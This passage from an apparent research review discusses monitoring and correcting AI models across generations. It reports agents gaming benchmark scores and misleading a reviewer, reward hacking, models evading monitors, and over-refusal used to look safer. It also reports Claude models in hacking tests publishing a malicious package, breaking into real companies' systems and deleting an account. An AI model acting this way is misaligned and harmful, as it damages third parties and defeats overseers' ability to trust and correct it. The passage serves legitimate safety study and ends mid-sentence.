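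The main advantage for oversight across generations is that the matrix needs no labels and has to be computed only once per model, so a developer can rebuild the lens for each successor instead of transferring it. But people still have to decide which words matter. In the experiment with the cheating model, the researchers counted words from a list about deception, so they already knew what they were looking for.

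The lens also covers only a small part of what happens inside the model. About 25 of these word directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, but the researchers do not claim that every harmful plan would appear in the lists. Well-practised behaviour can bypass this part of the model, so a model that deletes files out of something like habit might never have "forbidden" on its list. Some concepts also have no single-word name, and some lists make no sense to a human reader.

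### Monitors of actions and of written reasoning

An action monitor checks what a model does, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. It may be a fixed rule or another language model. A chain-of-thought monitor also checks the reasoning the model writes before and between its actions. If a model deletes a folder, an action monitor can detect the deletion but may not show whether the model knew the folder belonged to somebody else. The written reasoning might show this, possibly before the deletion, provided it remains legible and reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

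OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this as the reasoning containing less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI calling the decrease "substantial".

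OpenAI nonetheless rated Astra as better aligned than Sol, and most of the company's evidence of evasion came from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Insofar as those flags relied on written reasoning, part of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that had become harder to see. Flag counts alone cannot show how much, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra.

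A dimension measured only through written reasoning can become unmeasured in the next generation even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that do not rely on reasoning. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more worried about the precedent Astra's architecture might set for later models. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues look beyond reasoning in *Loss of Oversight*. They examine five sources of evidence about models, including behaviour and internal activations, and expect the foundations of current oversight to erode without intervention.

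### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

When generation N monitors its successor, the monitor is usually the weaker model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied this as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, using Elo ratings like those in chess. A gap of 400 points normally means the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven. The study also modelled a chain of generations, each overseeing its successor.

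| Game | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code (finding a planted flaw) | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success rates fell further for stronger systems. Even at the rate for debate, the chance of oversight succeeding across two such gaps in a row would be about 27% if the outcomes were independent. These results come from games, and the gap between two real generations might be much smaller than 400 points. Still, the differences in success rates between games suggest that the form of oversight matters a great deal. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several other methods designed to help a weaker overseer, including having a model criticise its own work.

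Later results are mixed. When Kramár and colleagues used language models to classify requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower error rate than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2.04% against 2.21%. A stronger monitor is evidently not always better when the task is mainly recognition. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The capability gap probably matters most when the stronger system is actively working against the weaker one, and a careless successor would be easier to oversee than a deceptive one.

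### Do monitors lag behind the models they watch?

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that a new model behaves differently from the old one starting on its first day in use, but the monitor keeps applying the old model's standards until someone updates the rules.

The primary source, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. The researchers used public documents to construct a generic AI developer, then applied hazard analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One hazard they derived is a "model swap discontinuity", a sudden mismatch between a new model and controls calibrated on the old one. They had no operational data and state that they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice, so the lag is a plausible prediction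 that the study did not measure.

The delay between an agent's actions and their review is better documented, since both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their internal coding agents after a session has ended. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week, and that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with a delay of around 30 minutes. That delay gives an agent time to delete a great deal before its session is checked.

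A developer can reduce the risk of a mismatch by testing the monitors on the new model before staff start to use it. OpenAI says it now requires an alignment evaluation before internal use of Astra and similar models. A developer can use such an evaluation to recalibrate the monitors, but only for faults that appear during it.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts of a model's work, of which 100 contain a particular fault. A monitor detects 80% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It produces 80 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 7% of its flags are correct. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 180 hours to review them all.

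A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or about 7,000 per million. When setting thresholds, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

The developer now has several ways to add to the first monitor:

| Arrangement | Bad transcripts found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
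| One monitor | 80 of 100 | 1,000 |
| A second monitor for the same fault, with independent mistakes | 96 of 100 | 2,000 |
| A second monitor that makes the same mistakes | 80 of 100 | 1,000 |
| Ten monitors for ten equally common faults | 800 of 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One monitor, then a check that passes 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 72 of 100 | 50 |

Each monitor for a new dimension adds about 1,000 false flags, or roughly 167 hours of review, whether or not the fault exists. If only ten transcripts contain the fault, review takes about 21 hours for every real case found. An AI system that proposes dozens of plausible dimensions can therefore create far more work than its developer can handle. If the number of monitors grows by half each generation and the number of transcripts does not grow, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 0.1% to about 0.013% over five generations to keep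 the review load constant.

The last row of the table shows why developers use AI to check the flags first. Doing so cuts review time from 180 hours to about 20, but the checking model discards eight real cases. Those eight may be the most important. If the checking model shares a blind spot with the successor, it will discard the same kind of case every time, and no person will see those cases.

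Developers can also save time by dropping monitors. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might gradually remove rules that have never produced a true alarm. But a working monitor for a severe fault that occurs once in ten million transcripts would usually have produced no true alarms either.

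## Experiments on correcting measured failures and on drift in unmeasured ones

Training can correct a fault only if something measures it, so errors should shrink on measured dimensions and persist or grow on the others. Researchers have mostly tested these two predictions separately. The evidence on correction is stronger, partly because it is easier to collect. A benchmark shows directly whether a fix worked, while studying drift requires measuring a dimension that training left unmeasured.

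### Correcting ten known failures

The most detailed evidence on correction comes from the August 2026 study in which Anthropic had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 fix ten known failures. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small open model (at most about 7 billion parameters) for roughly 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores on a forum before trying again. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model and training on benchmark questions, and a monitoring model checked the agents' code for violations.

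The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and the benchmarks for them used three disguises, so a method that handled only one would score badly. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents. A capability check on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following disqualified any method that made the model clearly less able. The researchers then audited the chosen models with Petri, the automated auditing tool, whose results they had not used to make the choice.

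A method's score on one benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest on 60% of questions before training and 80% after, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 80%, 50% and 10% have an average of 47% but a geometric mean of 34%. If the last share were zero, the overall score would also be zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting another.

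| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
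| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

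The rows are hard to compare because they involve different benchmarks and models. The figures are also probably somewhat too high, since each is the best of many noisy scores. But for all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, which the agents were not optimising. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained model also did better in the Petri audits for almost every failure and conversation length.

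The audits also suggest that, beyond some point, a higher benchmark score no longer indicates a safer model. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered the score to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Anthropic audited only four methods for each of these two failures, and it suggests other explanations, for example that such small models could not become much safer. One deception result is a small example of the danger of correcting only what one measures. A method from the bottom of the ranking slightly improved the benchmarks, but its audit score was 8.1, worse than the untrained model's.

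### One benchmark or several

The most useful result on coverage comes from a side experiment in which the researchers gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve on. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where the model got worse.

They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, where the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. On the benchmarks a team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

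A single test can thus leave much of a dimension unmeasured. The agents had corrected one version of the fault, but a developer with only that benchmark would have recorded a large improvement in the whole dimension. Correcting one version is less likely to produce good scores on benchmarks from several sources. One test may be enough to reveal a fault in a newly identified dimension, but it is probably not enough to train against.

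The prompt-injection experiment also shows that a single held-out test can mislead. The same method closed 69% of the gap on a third unseen benchmark, which was also the held-out benchmark in the main study. If the researchers had checked only that benchmark, they would have concluded that optimising a single benchmark works. The Petri audits are therefore better evidence that the main study's methods generalise than the held-out scores are.

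None of this widened coverage, because people chose the failures and the benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to test, and that its agents would then have nothing to optimise. It proposes two tools that could each raise the discovery rate. One would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic evaluation. The other would be a model that forecasts the next generation's failures, trained on which failures appeared in past generations.

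### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 researchers whose proposals the agents outperformed had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven failures. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to outperform the best human idea for a failure.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Each researcher submitted a proposal that somebody else implemented, while the agents made around 150 attempts per failure and learned from each one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a researcher with a second attempt might well have fixed that.

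In a separate comparison, the researchers started 30 new agent runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two sets reached similar scores. If this holds elsewhere, people would do more good by choosing what to measure than by suggesting fixes. The difference in cost also supports this, since an agent costs roughly $4 an hour and a researcher roughly $150.

Being able to run many agents is less of an advantage if they all do much the same thing. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that dominated the literature the agents had read. The lack of variety did little harm here because the approach worked. It would matter more in a search for unknown faults, since a thousand agents with the same idea of where to look would find little more than a single agent would.

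### A weaker model correcting a stronger one

Most of the study used a strong model to fix weak ones, but a plan for successive generations needs weaker models to fix stronger ones. In an early attempt at this, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and it had to address ten failures together.

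It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72% on the same audit.

Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the small difference does not show that most of the normal training is unnecessary. Anthropic's normal training presumably also addresses other behaviour, and the experiment does not show how the two versions would compare on it. Anthropic says the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. The experiment does show that a slightly weaker model can make large corrections to its successor when it has a good measurement to work from.

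### Where the error went instead

Anthropic also ran joint searches on two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with twelve agents working on each for a week. It used Petri to score ten kinds of harm. The overall score was the share of the ten that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of those improvements. A method that improved five of them by 40% each would score 20%. The best acceptable methods scored 21.6% on GLM-4-32B and 38.7% on Qwen2.5-72B.

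The ten scored dimensions rarely conflicted badly. On the smaller model, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten. Willingness to help with harmful tasks got worse in 135 attempts, but usually only slightly.

The conflict was with a dimension outside the ten, willingness to answer harmless requests. A model can look safer on almost any test by refusing more requests. The researchers expected this and added a check for it, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model. The highest-scoring attempt overall, at 48.0%, failed this check. Without the check, the search would have selected that attempt, which scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable method, and the developer would have had a less useful model that looked much safer. The four highest-scoring attempts on the larger model also made it worse at primary-school arithmetic.

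This is about the clearest experimental evidence that correction can move errors from scored dimensions into unscored ones. Refusing more was the easiest way to raise the score, and the agents do not appear to have been trying to make the model over-cautious. The researchers knew to check for excessive refusal because it is a familiar problem, but their checks would have missed a side effect that nobody had anticipated.

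### When agents game the score

The agents sometimes raised their scores without improving the model. A monitor that reviewed all 1,601 attempts afterwards found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Ten used training data built to imitate a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some attempts fell into more than one of these groups. No cheating attempt became a reported method. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Anthropic notes that these agents were not trying hard to hide.

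An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), found more inventive cheating. Published in April, it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

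gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained only on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across the nine copies, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

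On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task of predicting whether code was correct, an agent realised it could run the code and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. They would have been much harder to catch in a problem without a known right answer, and most proposed new dimensions lack one.

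The winning method, developed on chat data, transferred better to mathematics, where it recovered 0.94 of the gap, than to coding, where it recovered 0.47, still double the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. This trial tested a single idea with a simple scoring method, so it is weak evidence about what automated research could achieve at full scale. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a fix found on small models will work on the next generation.

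In its full write-up, Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. The August results support this, since the same kind of agent produced a useful fix when it had several benchmarks and a narrow fix when it had only one.

### Starting from a single example

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that needs people to supply only one example of a model behaving badly, rather than a set of benchmarks. The agent forms a hypothesis about what triggers the fault, then generates variations of that hypothesis, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. For every hypothesis, it writes both harmful queries and similar harmless ones so that it can detect whether a fix makes the model over-cautious. It sets aside the most unusual hypotheses for testing and trains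 the model on the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that covers several steps of the oversight loop, from noticing an odd episode to building an instrument to measure the behavior and then correcting it. They tried it on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks. On benchmarks from other researchers, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B's sycophancy failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, and its political neutrality score rose from 46% to 70%.

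After training, the sycophancy failure rate was much lower on the agent's own tests, at 5.3% even on the unusual hypotheses it had set aside. The two tests differ in many ways, so the gap between 5.3% and 42% does not measure how much the agent missed. But it suggests that an agent's own examples can cover a fault less fully than they appear to. A developer would want someone else, or at least a different model, to write the final test.

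The method was also less effective on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost other abilities easily during training. The agent therefore used 85% of its training data to preserve them, and sycophancy fell by little more than 2%. In all these experiments, a person had already recognised the example as a fault.

### A model that trains on its own answers

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence of drift. In *self-distillation*, a model (the student) trains to imitate a version of itself (the teacher) that sees extra text, such as a hint or feedback. The student learns to answer as if it had seen the text too. In the recursive form, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step. Developers are interested in such methods because they can improve a model without human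 supervision.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained two open models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, on 20 harmful requests that both models initially declined or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless phrase, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither phrase made the untrained models more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers then measured how often the trained models complied with 440 other harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

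| Training, with "Excellent" as the extra text | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful requests | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful and 15 harmless requests | 90% | 72% |
| Specially selected harmless requests | 70% | 83% |

Compliance rose gradually over successive passes through the 20 requests, reaching 94% after four passes for the Phi-4 model and 97% after six for the Qwen3 model. On average, each pass multiplied compliance by roughly 1.4 for Phi-4 and 1.2 for Qwen3. These multipliers resemble a drift factor, but a pass consists of only 20 small updates and isn't comparable to a whole generation of models.

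In these runs, the teacher wrote the answers with the extra text in its context. The effect was weaker and developed more slowly when the student wrote the answers without that text. Compliance with "Excellent" reached 47% to 57% after 30 to 50 passes, though the Qwen3 model reached 73% with "I like Owls".

In the control experiments, compliance did not rise when the teacher stayed fixed as the original model, and ordinary training on the same 20 safe answers slightly reduced it. Replacing the phrase with "Do not help with my request" also prevented the rise. The drift therefore seems to depend on both the teacher changing along with the student and certain kinds of extra text.

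A hypothetical calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts its reply with something other than a refusal 8% of the time, and the extra phrase multiplies this rate by 1.25. A student that copies a fixed teacher will reach 10% and stay there. If each student becomes the next teacher, the rate rises to 12.5% in the second round and about 75% after ten. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect this kind of amplification, and they found that the trained models differed from the originals mainly in the first few word fragments of their replies. They have not established the mechanism, and amplification alone does not explain why the small shifts added up in a harmful direction, because the phrases initially left compliance the same or lower.

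The result also held in a more realistic setting, in which a simulated user told to accept refusals and make only positive comments replaced the fixed phrase. The Qwen3 model's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

Scores on primary-school mathematics and instruction-following stayed about the same throughout the main experiment, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have seen nothing wrong. Larger models drifted more. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer, while compliance in the 32-billion-parameter model rose by 64 percentage points.

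The experiment covered only two model families, neither at the frontier. The researchers reported results from the pass with the worst misalignment, excluding passes where the model had started to produce nonsense, so the figures show how far drift can go rather than how far it usually goes. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause misalignment, and the researchers had to search for requests that did, using a misaligned model as a guide. Even then, scores on a second benchmark, which grades how harmful the replies are, rose only to 21% for Phi-4 and 24% for Qwen3.

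Refusal of harmful requests is also among the easiest behaviors to measure, and any serious developer tests it. The drift went unchecked only because nothing in the training loop scored refusals. The experiment shows that error can grow quickly along a dimension that training does not score, and that a simple test would have caught it. It cannot show how fast error grows along dimensions for which nobody has a test.

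### Rules that are easy and hard to check

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder kind of self-improvement, in which the open model Qwen3-8B revised its work on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Safeguards tracked how far its answers drifted and whether they broke certain rules. Quality rose by 18% in code and 17% in mathematics, with no violations. In truthfulness, quality rose by only 4%, with 170 violations across 63 tasks. More than half of these were fabrications, and most of the others were overconfident claims or forbidden system commands.

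The contrast fits the idea that error grows where measurement is weak. The rules for code covered things like valid syntax, which a program can check perfectly, whereas truthfulness is much harder to verify. But truthfulness may also be harder for the model to achieve, however well it is measured. The safeguards also stopped a run once drift passed a threshold, so the low overall drift is partly due to the experiment's design.

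The study is also unreliable in places. It gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another. The difference between the domains is probably too large to be explained by such errors, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Goals passed on through memory

A model can affect its successors without any training. Many AI agents keep notes that later sessions can read, and a new model may inherit the notes of the one it replaces. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a misaligned agent could use such notes to get a later, well-behaved agent to carry out its goal.

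In one of the 20 scenarios, the first agent considers a folder a security risk but lacks permission to delete it, so it leaves a note. A later agent, which has permission and is working on an unrelated task, reads the note and deletes the folder, destroying the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

Across 11 models, this kind of transfer succeeded in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the bad goal openly, and in 18% when they described only what the agent cared about. Weaker models could pass goals to more capable ones, and some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work. When Das and colleagues removed the bad goal from the first agent's instructions, the transfers stopped.

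The experiments had to use instructions to create the misalignment because current models do not generally pursue such goals. The figures therefore describe what could happen after an agent becomes misaligned, but not how often that happens.

Testing a new model by itself would miss this fault, because the second agent has nothing wrong with it until it reads the note. To oversee successive generations, a developer would have to measure each model together with everything it inherits, which has more dimensions than the model alone. In the cases used to compare defences, an AI system that audited the notes reduced successful transfers from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory tool still left 11% of transfers successful, because agents wrote their notes in ordinary files instead.

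### When dimensions affect each other

The numerical model left out links between dimensions. An invented example shows how much they can matter. Let x be a model's error in reward hacking and y its error in honesty. Suppose the next generation has

x(next) = 0.9x + 0.3y

y(next) = 0.3x + 0.9y

Each error would shrink by 10% a generation without the other. When both start at 1, they instead grow by 20% a generation, because each adds to the other. If the developer measures reward hacking and corrects it fully in every generation, the reward-hacking error x stays at zero and the honesty error y shrinks by 10% a generation, even though nobody measures honesty. Links like these make unmeasured error more dangerous when nobody corrects either fault, but less dangerous when somebody corrects one.

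There is experimental evidence that reward hacking spreads in this way. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned in situations unrelated to coding. They measured this with Petri audits and two invented scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Misalignment did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

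In this case, because cheating on tests is linked to wider misalignment and is fairly easy to detect, a developer who removes the opportunities for it can prevent other faults without testing for each. When Jose and Stastny repaired the coding problems so that cheating no longer worked, the wider misalignment did not appear. This is stronger evidence than Petrova and Burden's finding that models which do well on one behaviour tend to do well on others, because it comes from changing the training rather than comparing finished models. But it covers only one model and one kind of cheating.

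Training can also break the link between cheating and wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models they tested. Where inoculation works, the rate of cheating is no longer a useful sign of wider misalignment. A developer who relied on that sign would need to check that it still holds after every change in training.

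Jose and Stastny also tried to produce the same effect in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model passed every test of belief. It described reward hacking favourably, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. After it learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

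Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and misbehaviour instead of removing it. When they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, the later training had the intended effect. But the belief tests gave good results in both cases, so the tests did not show which intervention worked and which made the model worse. To find out, the researchers had to carry out the later training and then measure the wider misbehaviour directly.

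## Release audits of successive models, the incidents they missed and the responses

The record of released models shows which faults developers missed despite looking for them, whereas controlled experiments study faults that researchers planted or provoked. Anthropic's record is especially useful because the company has published both its audits and a long account of what those audits missed.

### How Anthropic's audits grew

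In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time. The assessment's ten headings ranged from hidden goals and sandbagging to jailbreaks and "high-agency behavior". The evidence came from automated audits, a company-wide testing exercise and a review of the models' behaviour during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The headings did not include recklessness or biased reasoning, the two faults behind the most serious incidents of the following summer.

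Many later additions came from watching models in use. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The model had sent emails without permission and, during an internal pilot, aggressively collected login tokens. Two months later, staff discovered Claude Mythos Preview's recklessness in much the same way.

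| Date | Model | What Anthropic newly tested or reported | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | A full alignment assessment under ten headings | Risks identified in Anthropic's research |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Help with harmful tasks during computer use; unauthorised emails; token collection | New evaluations and an internal pilot |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Recklessness in long sessions | Staff using early versions for real work |
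| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and its successors | Impossible hacking exercises, sandbox escapes and biased reasoning | Break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 series | Misuse of logins and files outside a weakened sandbox | A new test, built after the break-ins |

The number of dimensions or tests is a poor measure of coverage. For the 2025 card, Anthropic gave each model tens of thousands of prompts, many of them plainly harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.4% of the harmful requests, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99.0%. These tests measured one dimension, and both models were already close to the maximum on it. Naming a new dimension can also give a false impression of coverage. Recklessness was a known fault from April 2026, but Anthropic's tests still did not reveal in advance how reckless Claude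 Mythos 5 could be.

### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes seven test runs, grouped into four incidents, in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems. Each run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to hack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not specify which systems were within bounds. They said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

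One outside partner, Irregular, built all the exercises. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of released products, as is normal in such tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. | The session timed out. |
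| Internal research model | Its target shut down on schedule. It searched for the target on the open internet and broke into an unrelated system. | It recognised a real company and stopped. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. | The company's system stopped responding. |
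| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target by accident and tried to abort, but the abort command did not work. It then entered a stranger's machine and read one person's details. | It used up its token budget. |

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and found the first three incidents the next day. It could initially reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In its public report of 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently attacked real targets after mistaking them for part of a simulation.

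In September the company withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude had written. (It also corrected the September account a day after publication, reducing the number of systems the research model had entered from several to one.)

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults. The first is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. To test for it, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence that way in only 1% of cases in the original run. The gap was smaller for the research model, 66% against 31%, while it was trying to work out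 whether the internet was real.

The other fault is the recklessness that Mythos Preview had already shown. The researchers studied it by replaying the Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when it was told unambiguously that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

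The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within bounds came last in the context, but in 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. This suggests that short audits can miss violations, because a model may obey a rule it has just read and override it a few steps later.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When given extra evidence that the company was real, it interacted with the company's system almost as often as without it (67% compared with 69%). A notice forbidding access reduced this rate to 23%, with nearly all of the remaining access read-only, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would therefore have missed the effect of these restrictions, which mattered most for this model.

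The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it appeared. In replays from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the researchers changed the instructions to let it give up without penalty, it always abandoned the task soon after losing its target. Whether a test lets a model quit without penalty may affect the result as much as the model's general caution does.

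It is unclear whether Mythos 5 was deceiving anyone. In 44 of the 234 actions where it explicitly called the environment simulated, its internal activations showed signs that it represented the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The model never tried to hide what it had done.

### Why the audits missed the severity

Anthropic says these incidents were more severe forms of known kinds of misalignment. Claude Fable 5 had already rationalised price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. But Anthropic had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It is now adapting its audits to include impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents.

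A decision during training also contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks that taught the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The company worried that these tasks were making the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

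Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a partly trained Mythos 5 and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The experiment used more tasks than Anthropic had originally removed, so the gap overstates the effect of that one decision, perhaps by a lot. Still, it shows how a fault can reach a released model when tests detect only a small decline and the gain in usability is obvious.

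Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents. When it went back and tested older models, it obtained a rare measurement of how error had changed along a dimension that had received little attention:

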